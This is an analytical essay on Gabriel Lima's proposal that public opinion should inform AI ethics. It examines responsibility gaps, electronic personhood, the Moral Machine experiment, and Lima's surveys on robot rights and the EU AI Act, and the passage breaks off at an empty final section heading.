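# Gabriel Lima's descriptive AI ethics and its critics

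## The argument that public opinion should inform AI ethics

Gabriel Lima works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and understand computers. Lima has been a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, Germany, since 2023. Lima's first two degrees are from KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea. The data scientist Meeyoung Cha supervised Lima's master's thesis there and co-wrote most of Lima's early papers.

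In 2020 Lima and Cha proposed descriptive AI ethics. The name draws on an old distinction in moral philosophy between descriptive ethics, the empirical study of what people believe is right or wrong, and normative ethics, which argues from reasons and principles about what is in fact right or wrong. For example, a descriptive survey might show that most people want to punish a robot that injured someone, while a normative argument might hold that the robot cannot deserve punishment because it does not understand what it did. Lima and Cha want data on public opinion and normative work on AI to inform each other in repeated rounds. Their test case is responsibility for the harm that AI systems cause.

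### The responsibility gap and electronic persons

Matthias set out the philosophical problem in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to do otherwise. Ordinary machines fit this view well because the manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and hands control to the operator through the manual. The operator is then responsible for whatever the machine does within its specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it departs from it. A system that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit, because nobody could have predicted the rule it would be following at the time of an accident.

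One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms in return, and a false alarm can harm a patient financially and emotionally. The programmer did the best anyone could, and no doctor was there to check the result. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is not realistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning a class of harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

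Some philosophers deny that any such gap exists. *The ethics of autonomous technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI law and policy, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create one, and that a gap need not be a problem if it exists. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, mention two more critics. Johnson holds that gaps arise only if designers let them, and Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for that choice. Lima and Cha's group takes no position on whether the gap is real.

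Legal personhood might offer a way round the problem. It is the status of holding rights or duties in law, and corporations have it, as does the Whanganui River in New Zealand. In February 2017 the European Parliament, in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. This was the last of six options, after compulsory insurance and compensation funds, and was meant only for "the long run". Parliament also stated that for now responsibility must lie with a human. Even so, AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea, and legal scholars warned that companies would use their machines to avoid responsibility, but hardly anyone had asked the public.

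### Four premises

Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, make the case for asking in a few pages. They wrote the paper for Ethics in Design, a workshop at a 2020 conference on computer-supported cooperative work, and posted it online the following January. They do not number their premises, but the argument comes apart into four:

1. Holding someone responsible depends partly on how ordinary people understand agency, meaning what it takes to count as the author of an act.
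2. The public bears the harms of AI systems and is therefore a stakeholder in how society deals with them.
3. The companies that build these systems have reasons to ignore public input or to steer regulation their own way.
4. Where public opinion and the law conflict, it is better to find out before the conflict causes trouble.

They conclude that public opinion is "precious and indispensable" to AI ethics. That could mean that regulators should consult the public, treating its opinion as information while remaining free to decide against it. It could also mean that regulators should defer to the public, letting its opinion settle the matter or at least outweigh a conflicting principle.

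The premise about agency comes from two legal philosophers, Brożek and Jakubiec (2017), in *On the legal responsibility of autonomous machines*, who wrote that people's ascriptions of responsibility are "always mediated through the folk-psychological understanding of agency". Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Lima and Cha quote this line without the words that introduce it, "Our claim is not normative". Brożek and Jakubiec were explaining how a law can fail. A parliament may declare a machine liable, but if citizens cannot see a machine as the author of what it does, the rule stays "law in books" and never becomes "law in action". (Corporations escape the difficulty, they argue, because some human being always stands behind what a corporation does.)

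So lawmakers have a reason to learn how people think about agency, and those views may limit which laws will work, but lawmakers have no reason yet to think the views are right. The limit may also be loose, since Brożek and Jakubiec's own example of law that people struggle to follow is tax law, and states still collect taxes. Antonia Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht, goes further and calls it a misconception that AI systems cannot be legally responsible because they are not "real agents".

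The stakeholder premise supports deference to public opinion more strongly than the other three do. Lima and Cha hold that those most affected by AI must have a say in its design and regulation. If having a stake gives a person's opinion some weight of its own, a regulator cannot just note the opinion and move on. But Lima and Cha also write that society should weigh the public's opinion against other parties' opinions. The premise also fits poorly with the survey method. Most adults will never appear before a judge who uses a risk score to set bail, and the argument from harm gives the defendant a much stronger claim than it gives a typical survey respondent.

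Lima and Cha cite work on companies that use their own systems as liability shields, shift deserved blame onto an algorithm, or adopt superficial measures to look ethical. They infer that universities and public bodies should lead the research on public values. This is a sensible point about who should run the consultation, but it does not support deferring to public opinion. If anything, it counts against doing so, because a company with the money and motive to steer regulators can try to steer public opinion too, and the more it succeeds, the less reason there is to treat that opinion as authoritative.

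Later evidence supports the premise about conflict. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 Americans written cases in which generative AI contributed to an injury, such as a faked kidnapping or a loss of data, and asked them to divide the fault as a jury would. Thirty-six per cent put some of it on the AI system, which no American court can do. (Brożek and Jakubiec had guessed, mainly from a thought experiment, that people would stop treating a machine as an agent once they knew what it was.) Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. The shift to victims matters because American courts reduce a victim's compensation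 in proportion to the victim's own fault, and in some states any fault eliminates it.

It took an experiment to find this clash between lay opinion and law, which could cost injured people money. Nguyen and colleagues consulted public opinion and then proposed to protect victims from its side effect, suggesting a narrow rule change that would let a victim collect the full sum due from any one careless deployer or user. They do not propose making AI systems legal persons, even though a third of mock jurors treat them that way. Lima and Cha are less clear on this point. They want policymakers to resolve such contradictions early so that policy will "reflect public expectations", which implies that the law should change to match public opinion.

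### The iterative model, with an invented case

Lima and Cha propose a loop to connect public opinion with argument. An invented case can illustrate its steps. A hospital uses a program that reads chest scans and keeps learning from new ones. The program misses a patient's tumour, the patient loses eight months of treatment, and someone has to decide who pays.

Philosophers first turn the responsibility gap into questions that other people can answer, such as whether it is fair to make a manufacturer pay for an error nobody could have foreseen, and whether it matters that the hospital chose to buy the program. Empirical researchers then put these questions to the public in interviews as well as questionnaires, because Lima and Cha think numbers alone would miss the intricacy of people's views. The researchers might find, for example, that 70% want the manufacturer to pay and 30% want the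 program itself to pay something as well.

Philosophers use the results to deepen their analysis of what regulators and developers should do, and they explain this analysis in terms that policymakers and non-experts can follow. The findings also guide the design of future systems. For example, the manufacturer might start recording what the program learns from each batch of scans, so that the next dispute is easier to settle. Developers then affect the rules through lobbying and self-regulation. New systems and arguments raise new questions, and the process repeats.

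Suppose a philosopher holds that nobody should pay for a harm they could not have foreseen, but 70% of the public reject what that principle implies. The philosopher might take the survey as evidence against the principle and give it up. Another might keep the principle and advise the government to explain itself better. Both have used public data to aid normative research, which is all the model requires, and Lima and Cha give no rule for weighing opinion against principle to decide which response is correct.

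Interviews would make things harder. Suppose they show that many of the 70% believe engineers wrote every diagnostic rule by hand. Their answer rests on a factual mistake, so it seems right to count it for less, but the model has no rule for how much less. If the researchers correct the mistake, ask again, and support drops to 50%, the model also has no rule for whether to accept that result or start another round.

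Lima and Cha had reasons to avoid a formula. Edmond Awad and others had proposed modeling moral judgments mathematically and turning people's choices into policy statements. Lima and Cha call this proposal extremely valuable, but they object that it leaves out the plurality of people's judgments, and that treating those judgments as objective truths could reinforce discrimination. They also have doubts about basing AI ethics on moral dilemmas like those that the Moral Machine, an online platform about self-driving cars, put to millions of people. These worries about formulas are fair, but they do not help the hospital's patient, since two careful ethicists could follow Lima and Cha's model on the same data and give a court opposite advice.

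### What the companion paper adds

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. Lima and Cha (2020) had distinguished three of them earlier that year in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, a paper for a workshop at the main conference on human-computer interaction.

Blameworthiness has the most conditions: moral agency, a causal link to the harm, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The scan-reading program meets only the causal condition. Its developers are free moral agents, but because the program learns, it is doubtful that they knew what it would do, or even that they caused the error. Accountability applies to someone whose role was to bring about or prevent the outcome, and it requires a causal link and the capacity to act responsibly. The program lacks that capacity because it does not understand the moral consequences of its output. Liability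 is a duty to compensate, and the law often imposes it on parties who did nothing wrong. Lima and Cha note that after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, the safety operator received most of the blame and Uber paid compensation.

In the invented survey, "Who should pay?" is a question about liability, but some respondents may have answered one about blame. The law could make the program pay, as 30% of respondents want, but only if it made the program an electronic person with its own assets or insurance. A human or a company would have to provide the money.

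The companion paper also relies more on public opinion than the later one does. Lima and Cha argue that people look for someone to blame, so they may blame an AI system simply because it caused the harm, whether or not it meets the other conditions. This is close to what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap. On this basis, they suggest that society might in future consider holding autonomous systems responsible alongside people, though they grant that this would not be a comprehensive solution. The suggestion needs another premise, because a crowd can blame an innocent man, and that gives a court no reason to blame him too.

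### Has the claim become stronger?

*Descriptive AI Ethics* presents data on public opinion as a way of "aiding normative ethics research". Lima and colleagues were also cautious in the final version of their punishment study, published in 2021. They reported that researchers who study automated vehicles think governments should not write public opinion wholesale into law, because some of it is biased or irrational, but that knowing it helps regulators prepare for conflicts.

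Lima's later statements use stronger wording. In a CV of May 2025, Lima (2025) states the primary objective as making AI development and regulation "aligned with the opinions of marginalized groups". On a personal website, as of April 2026, Lima wants the development and governance of AI to "reflect the values, expectations, and opinions" of the people who use AI systems or feel their effects. Judging by the wording alone, this is a stronger claim than before, because aligning a law with an opinion requires more than taking the opinion into account.

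The group whose opinion counts has also changed. In 2020 it was mostly the general public, in 2025 marginalized groups, and in 2026 users and the people affected. These groups will sometimes disagree, and the CV implies that the views of the marginalized should then take priority. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule for weighting opinions, but it rests on a principle about injustice that no survey could supply.

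The CV and homepage should not be given too much weight, because researchers state their aims there in a line or two without arguing for them. The website also includes the more modest aim of informing debates. The stronger language was there from the start, in the 2020 workshop paper, which referred to embedding the public's values and opinions in AI and its regulation. The emphasis is mainly what has changed, and no published argument for deference to public opinion has accompanied that change.

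Lima still moves between the two positions in recent research. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act*, Lima, Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems. They compared the answers with the European Union's AI law, which sorts systems into tiers of risk and bans those in the top tier. Respondents rated all 48 systems as moderately risky, whatever their tier. Lima and colleagues take this as a reason to bring the law closer to public opinion, because it challenges the tiers and supports minimum rules for all AI. But they also take it as a sign that laypeople may be unable to tell one level of risk from another, and recommend better public education about AI.

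## The Moral Machine and what Lima's proposal changes

Other researchers had already consulted the public about AI on a much larger scale when Lima and Cha made their proposal. In June 2016 a team centred on the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. By the time Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) in *Nature*, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million decisions. Lima and Cha criticise this line of work but also borrow from it.

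### How the experiment worked

Each screen showed two versions of the same crash. In one example, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor had to click on the preferable of the two outcomes.

Each session had thirteen of these dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six traits twice each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software also varied whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In all, there were nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

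The team estimated each factor's weight using conjoint analysis, a statistical method that infers what people care about from their choices between bundles of features. The result for age was 0.49, meaning that young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than old characters', averaged over the other factors. In a two-way choice, the young therefore survived about three times in four. The figure would be about the same if every visitor favoured the young to that degree, or if half always saved the young and the other half ignored age.

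The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors had weaker preferences for saving women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million people filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and differences in age, gender, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the preferences.

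Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

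The Moral Machine's respondents were all volunteers who had found the website, and most were young men, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent any country, but they point out that the clusters match cultural groupings known from other research. This match suggests that the answers reflect something real about each country, but a government can't learn from it how its older women would have answered.

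### The case for asking

Iyad Rahwan, one of the project's leaders, calls the wider programme "society in the loop" and set it out in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). It aims to let people "program, debug, and monitor the algorithmic social contract" between themselves and the algorithms that govern them. As *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) summarises it, stakeholders would vote and negotiate on trade-offs, such as whether to add a feature that makes pedestrians safer and passengers less safe.

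The team claims less for the Moral Machine itself. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the team says that no one should turn the answers directly into policy or code, but that experts can draw on them, perhaps to break a tie. For example, a German government commission recommended programming cars to reduce injuries overall but also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, and it is hard to see how an engineer could follow both rules.

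Experts might also use the answers to anticipate public opposition. The same commission prohibited any distinction by age, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under such a rule. They add that citizens will not buy self-driving cars if they reject the cars' ethics, even if ethicists agree with one another. These are reasons to know what the public thinks, but Awad told Inside Science that experts need not cater to preferences they find problematic.

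Awad and colleagues are less careful near the end of the 2018 paper, where they describe machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what it believes is right and to make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". The philosopher John Harris attacked this more ambitious project in *The Immoral Machine* (2019). He describes the aim as discovering public morality and programming cars accordingly, and calls the assumptions behind it "breathtakingly reckless". In Nature in 2019, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin also denied that the experiment is a basis for policy. It is easy to read the 2018 passage as Harris does, but the team's other statements rule that reading out.

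### When equal treatment is an option

Moral Machine users could not say outright that a trait should not count. Bigman and Gray tested how much this mattered in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They randomly gave 2,352 people in the United States and Britain one of two questionnaires. One asked, trait by trait, which group self-driving cars should kill to save the other, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other added the option of treating both groups' lives equally. When choosing between men and women, 87.7% of people given two options saved women, while 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment. About 80% also chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, although age had produced one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine's results.

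Bigman and Gray ask readers to imagine that the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted cars on the road that discriminate by race.

In a published reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing and the third did not, though it could equally have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and kill without considering the trait. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still chose it for gender and 84.7% for social status, so the wording explains only part of the result.

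The team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set for each factor after their thirteen dilemmas, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for age or for crossing legally. The one clear reversal was on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues conceded that people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the earlier bias. The sliders are weaker evidence on age than they look, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the forced choices just made, which could have influenced even the people who moved it.

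So the two teams roughly agree about gender, fitness and status, but disagree about age. This matters even to a regulator who only wants to be informed about public opinion, because the two studies give opposite results on the German rule against age distinctions. The rule conflicts with public opinion in the Moral Machine's data, but four in five people in Bigman and Gray's samples agree with it.

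### One crash and a rule for every car

An extra option would not meet the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques's objection. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques (2019) writes that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy", and an answer that seems acceptable in one crash may be terrible as a rule for every car. If all cars swerved away from children and towards the elderly, children could run about safely in a supermarket car park while elderly shoppers risked being killed. If cars swerved onto the pavement to save people in the road, everyone would have a reason to walk in the road. If cars spared only pedestrians who crossed legally, the policy would in effect make death the penalty for jaywalking.

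Thinking about rules also allows for solutions that the website excluded. Jaques suggests guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines, and perhaps leaving the remaining cases to chance.

Jaques is right that a choice about one crash is poor evidence for a rule. But Jaques also blames the focus on single cases for the prejudice in the answers, and Bigman and Gray's results suggest a different cause. Their two-option questionnaire asked about self-driving cars in general and still reproduced the Moral Machine's preferences, which largely disappeared only when people could choose to treat everyone equally. Jaques could answer that people asked a general question still don't picture the car park. That seems plausible, and researchers could test it by describing the car park first. Jaques does not reject public involvement, and hopes to design a game about the structural questions that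 is as much fun as the original.

The Moral Machine team has conceded part of the point. Real cars mostly shift small risks between people, for instance by giving a cyclist more room and a truck less, and over millions of miles these shifts decide who dies. Fifteen passengers and five cyclists might die under one program, and one passenger and nineteen cyclists under another. The team accepts that its dilemmas do not settle which program is better, but considers them a useful place to start.

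### Lima and Cha's two complaints

Lima and Cha criticise the focus on dilemmas, as others have, because dilemmas may not represent most of the situations where AI will affect people. A program that misses a tumour, for example, has not chosen between two groups of victims. Awad and colleagues answer a similar point by arguing that society must agree on rules for crash dilemmas in advance, however rare they are. This is a fair defence of studying crashes, but it doesn't address Lima and Cha's doubt that conclusions about crashes transfer to other uses of AI.

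Lima and Cha were criticizing a different paper when they complained that mathematical models oversimplify disagreement and may reinforce discrimination. In that paper, Awad, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Beishui Liao proposed in 2020 to combine ethical principles with public opinion. Lima and Cha add that such a model leaves out the many actions open to an AI system.

Much of this applies to the Moral Machine too. It offered two actions, and an average like its 0.49 for age can hide a divided public. Its figures for social status show how discrimination could arise, because a car that followed them would treat rich and poor least equally in the countries that are already most unequal. Awad and colleagues do report the differences between countries at length and call some of them an obstacle to universal rules, but they give much less attention to disagreement within a country.

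Lima and Cha nevertheless keep the central idea of society in the loop. When they argue that society should weigh the public's opinion against everyone else's, they cite Rahwan and use his phrase, the "algorithmic social contract".

### What changes and what stays

The main change from the Moral Machine is that Lima and Cha mostly ask who should answer for what a machine did, rather than what it should do. Lima's surveys have covered rights for AI and robots, responsibility for bail decisions, and compensation for harm. Courts and legislatures have to settle such matters even if trolley-style crashes never happen.

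Lima and Cha also want qualitative methods alongside numbers, but practice has changed less than the proposal suggests. The 2026 survey about the EU's AI law relied on rating scales and a choice between banning a system, regulating it "in some way" and leaving it unregulated. Lima and colleagues did ask for written answers in a pilot, which showed that people took "rule of law" to mean a set of legal rules and missed the idea that governments must obey the law too. The researchers therefore rewrote their questions in simpler language. Clicks on a picture would not have exposed that mistake. But the main results are still numbers, which don't show why someone wants a book-summarising program regulated.

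Other features stayed much the same. Lima and colleagues recruited respondents online, through a survey company that set quotas for age and gender. This is a clear improvement on counting whoever visits a website, although panel members also volunteer. Each respondent judged four of the 48 systems from one-line descriptions, such as "An AI system intended to be used to summarize books". The main result on risk is again an average.

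The Moral Machine work that Lima and Cha set out to improve also shares Lima's stated purpose of informing policy, and the same ambiguity about whether to consult the public or defer to it. Lima and colleagues cite the Moral Machine team's 2020 article on crowdsourcing in support when they offer their findings to policymakers who want rules "aligned with the public's perception of AI systems". In that article, the team leaves decisions to policy experts but also hopes for the best possible alignment between regulation and citizens' preferences.

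### Which criticisms carry over

None of these critics was writing about Lima, and some of their criticisms do not apply to his proposal. Questions about responsibility do not depend on rare crashes or require a car to recognise an executive or a homeless person. Harris's criticism of programming machines by popular morality also mostly does not apply, since a survey about who should compensate a patient does not determine how the machine behaves.

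Bigman and Gray's result does apply to Lima's work, because Lima's respondents also choose from a list that researchers wrote. "Regulated in some way" is an easy option to pick when it is presented without drawbacks. Lima and colleagues recognise the general danger, and criticise the European Commission's consultation for presenting its risk-based approach as the only alternative. The worry that averages hide disagreement applies wherever the result is an average, as does the broader objection that an average opinion cannot show what is right.

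Jaques's objection applies in a changed form to Lima's 2026 survey. Lima and colleagues asked about policy directly, which is an advantage over the Moral Machine, but each person judged a few systems one at a time. Most respondents wanted regulation for the systems they saw, and Lima and colleagues take this as support for minimum rules covering all AI. They did not ask respondents what total burden such rules would impose, or whether respondents would still want the rules given that burden.

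The problem is worse when the question is about a single accident. In the invented hospital case, most people might want the manufacturer to pay for the missed tumour. If that became a general rule, manufacturers could withdraw their programs from hospitals that have no specialist to check the scans, and patients there would lose the only reading their scans get.

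## What Lima's surveys measure, and the objections to their method

Jaques's objection assumes that people have a view about a single case but have not considered it as a general rule. On many questions about AI, people may have no view until a researcher asks for one. Few people have wondered whether a robot should own property, so a respondent's answer could be a conviction or something made up on the spot, and a rating scale records both in the same way. Two of Lima's surveys help to tell these apart. In one, the researchers tried to change people's minds. In the other, they asked about so many AI systems that the answers show how well people distinguished between them.

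### Eleven rights for robots

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, surveyed 1,270 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked about eleven rights that future robots or AI programs might hold. Four mostly concerned legal dealings: suing and being sued, holding assets, entering contracts and owning copyright. The others were free speech, a nationality, free choice of occupation, pay, privacy, life, and protection from cruel treatment.

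Participants rated their agreement with a statement about each right on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from −2 to 2. They then read one of four short messages about legal personhood and rated a second set of statements about the same rights.

Before the messages, average support was below zero for ten of the eleven rights and only slightly above zero for the other, protection from cruel treatment (0.17). The rights to hold assets (−0.98) and to life (−0.96) had the least support, while copyright and free speech both averaged −0.39.

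The messages took about 98 seconds to read on average. The table lists their effects as Hedges' g, the change in the average answer divided by the spread of the answers.

| What the message explained | Readers | Effect on support (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Some non-human entities, such as companies and the Whanganui River, already hold rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| The law does not reserve personhood for humans | 296 | 0.28 |
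| Scholars disagree about what personhood requires | 286 | 0.14 |
| Women, enslaved people and children have not always had full rights | 382 | 0.13 |

Among people whose average answer had opposed the rights, 16.6% ended up in favour. But the four groups add up to all 1,270 participants, so everyone saw a message. Without a group that saw none, nobody can tell how many of the 16.6% would have changed sides anyway from answering similar questions a second time.

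Lima and colleagues consider whether participants changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. They reply that participants spent long enough on the messages to digest them, and that support rose consistently instead of moving at random. The second reply doesn't work, because all the messages leaned towards granting rights, so participants who wanted to please the researchers would also have moved consistently in that direction.

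The differences between the messages are better evidence. The least effective message raised support by 0.13 points on the five-point scale, and the most effective by 0.41. If answering twice had the same effect on everyone, and the least effective message did not lower support, then at least 0.28 points of the larger rise came from the most effective message. Some of that could still reflect participants' wish to please the researchers, because a list of rivers and companies with rights makes the researchers' aim fairly obvious.

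### What changes when the wording changes

Lima and colleagues also varied the wording of the statements. Some mentioned the machine only indirectly ("Valid contracts can have robots as parties"), some made it the subject ("Robots should receive payment for their work"), and some used the word "right" explicitly. On contracts, the indirect wording raised initial support by at least 0.46 in the same units as the table. The most effective message, which took a minute and a half to read, raised support for that right by 0.44, so the wording had as large an effect as the message.

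The effect did not always run in the same direction. The explicit wording increased support for copyright, and the indirect wording reduced support for a right to life. Some of the effect is reasonable, because the statements differ in more than style. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" states a limit on what owners may do with their property, which a statement about a robot's right to life only implies.

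Wording matters most for protection against cruel treatment, the one right that people seemed to favour. Support fell by at least 0.39 when the statement called this protection a "right". Assuming that a third of participants saw each wording, a rough calculation from the published figures puts the average for that version slightly below zero. Lima and colleagues conclude that people object to cruelty towards machines but do not want to give them a right against it. This fits the robot ethicist Kate Darling's argument that social robots should be protected because people who abuse them may become crueller to one another. Her argument does not depend on robots having moral status.

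Survey answers about responsibility also depend on which meaning of the word the researchers use, so a single question about who is "responsible" could show either a difference between AI and humans or none. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, with about 200 people each, covering eight notions of responsibility. Participants blamed AI programs and human judges about equally and held them about equally liable, but they thought the humans had more authority, more of the necessary skills and a stronger obligation to see the task done.

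### Unformed opinions or open minds?

On one reading, the robot rights study shows that these opinions are too unformed to guide policy. If a few cards on a screen can shift them, an advertising campaign could probably shift them further.

The other reading is that people reason when they are informed. Many may have begun with the false belief that only humans can hold legal rights, and reconsidered when they learned otherwise. The details give this some support. The message about non-human rights holders had its largest effects on suing, contracts and assets, with rises of 0.55 to 0.60 points, and these are things that companies can already do. None of the messages had a significant effect on protection from cruelty, which has little to do with legal personhood. (Lima and colleagues put this down to its higher starting point, but 0.17 on a scale that goes up to 2 left plenty of room.)

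However, the same message mentioned that companies can sue and enter contracts, so people repeating what they had just read would have produced a similar pattern. A river having rights shows that the law could give rights to a robot, but it is no reason to think that the law should.

Lima and colleagues acknowledge that most of their messages were somewhat one-sided, and they recommend testing an opposing one. For example, a message could explain the worry that companies would use robots with legal personhood to escape liability. If it lowered support by as much as the others raised it, the result would still be inconclusive, since both messages contain relevant information. A better test would give some people both sides and a control group neither, then ask everyone again a month later. Opinions that people reached by reasoning should mostly last.

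The second reading seems closer to the truth, but it gives little support to the idea that regulators should defer to public opinion. If regulators defer to informed opinion, the result depends on who chooses the information. The study is more useful to a regulator who only wants to consult the public. Even after the most effective message, the average stayed below zero for all ten rights that people had initially opposed, so the direction of opinion was fairly robust, although its strength was not.

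### Three tiers and forty-eight systems

The 2026 survey about the EU's AI Act asked about technology that mostly exists already, so one might expect firmer views. The Act has three tiers:

- Systems with unacceptable risk are illegal, because no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. One example is a program that infers students' emotions in class.
- High-risk systems, such as one that decides which employees get promoted, must meet mandatory requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight.
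- Minimal-risk systems, such as a program that summarises books, face only voluntary codes under this scheme.

Two legal scholars on the team, Gasiola and Zufall, classified 10 of the survey's 48 systems as prohibited, 26 as high-risk and 12 as minimal-risk. Small differences can change a system's category. For example, a program that estimates for the police whether someone will commit a crime is high-risk if it uses criminal records, but prohibited if it uses personality.

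The paper's abstract gives 1,421 participants, but its methods section reports an analysis of 1,413, after the removal of people who failed attention or comprehension checks. The results are based on the smaller number, since the main regressions use 5,652 judgments, which is exactly four per person and about 118 per system. For each system, respondents rated the risk to ten rights and three other values, such as democracy, from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme).

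The tiers differed most clearly on the right to liberty, which the questionnaire described as freedom to act "without undue physical restraint or coercion". Prohibited systems scored 0.67 points higher than minimal-risk ones, with high-risk systems in between. Lima and colleagues reason that people whose views of risk matched the Act's would have put prohibited systems near 6 and minimal-risk systems between 0 and 2. That gap of at least four points would be about six times the actual one.

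This benchmark is too strict, because the Act does not claim that each prohibited system is an extreme risk to every right. A lawyer who supports all the bans could rate a program that guesses people's sexual orientation for advertisers as a grave threat to privacy and equality, but only a slight one to physical liberty. A small gap on a single right is therefore weak evidence that the public disagrees with the Act.

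Averaged over all systems, the risk ratings for each right ranged only from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data. The published figures imply that the minimal-risk systems, which include a film recommender, a travel adviser and the book summariser, averaged more than 2 out of 6 even for the risk to a fair trial. It is hard to see how a film recommender could threaten anyone's trial. Many respondents seem to have had a general unease about AI that raised their ratings for every right.

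### "Regulated in some way"

After rating the risks, respondents chose one of three policies for each system. The regressions imply the following shares, in per cent.

| Tier under the AI Act | Ban | Regulate in some way | Do not regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 8.5 | 80.9 | 10.6 |
| High risk | 13.6 | 80.2 | 6.2 |
| Unacceptable risk | 17.6 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

Support for a ban doubled from the bottom tier to the top, so people noticed some difference. But roughly four in five chose the middle answer whatever the system was. Lima and colleagues see this as support for minimum rules, which they compare to the EU's data protection law. That law covers all processing of personal data and adjusts the necessary measures to the risk.

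On their conference slides, Lima and colleagues draw an arrow from "regulated in some way" to the Act's mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, but the phrase covers far more than those requirements. Respondents could choose it if they wanted a label on AI-written summaries or a licensing authority. Those content with existing data protection law might choose it too, since that law is already a form of regulation. It is also a comfortable answer for people with no opinion, because the alternatives are to prohibit a product or leave it entirely alone.

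For the last of their four systems, respondents also rated the importance of ten specific requirements from the Act, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The average ratings ranged from 4.05 to 4.58 out of 6 and hardly varied by tier. These ratings are better evidence for minimum rules because they concern actual duties. But respondents rated how important it was to include each duty "in the regulation of the AI system", a wording that presupposes regulation and does not mention its costs. Few people would call accuracy or safety unimportant when asked this way.

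Lima and colleagues concede that their results may have explanations other than respondents' inability to tell levels of risk apart. Respondents may have struggled with thirteen abstract rights and values, even in simplified language. The one-line descriptions may also have led them to picture several different uses of a system and answer cautiously.

The descriptions are a particular problem for measuring support for the Act's bans. The Act prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, but Lima and colleagues left out the harm to avoid pushing respondents towards a ban. Respondents read about a system that infers a person's income to show targeted political advertising. Someone could be content for that system to be regulated rather than banned and still support the actual prohibition.

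Answers barely differed between Germany, Spain, France and the United States, which surprised Lima and colleagues because earlier research had found different attitudes to privacy in these countries. They take this similarity as initial support for international minimum standards. But people who are unsure will tend to choose the middle of a scale in any country, so the similarity could come from shared uncertainty as easily as from shared values.

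The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement *AI Regulation in Focus* (2026) reports that the study won a research prize from the French data protection authority and the social science school EHESS. In the same announcement, Zufall asks whether future regulation should depend on the technical characteristics of AI systems instead of tiers of risk. That may be a good idea, but the survey can't support it, because respondents compared systems only by their uses.

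The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments Parliament approved that June as maintaining the EU law's focus on risk. The amendments also add a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. Lima and colleagues' list contained nothing so obviously harmful, and their finding that people are reluctant to ban AI systems might have been different if it had.

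### Samples, repetition and interviews

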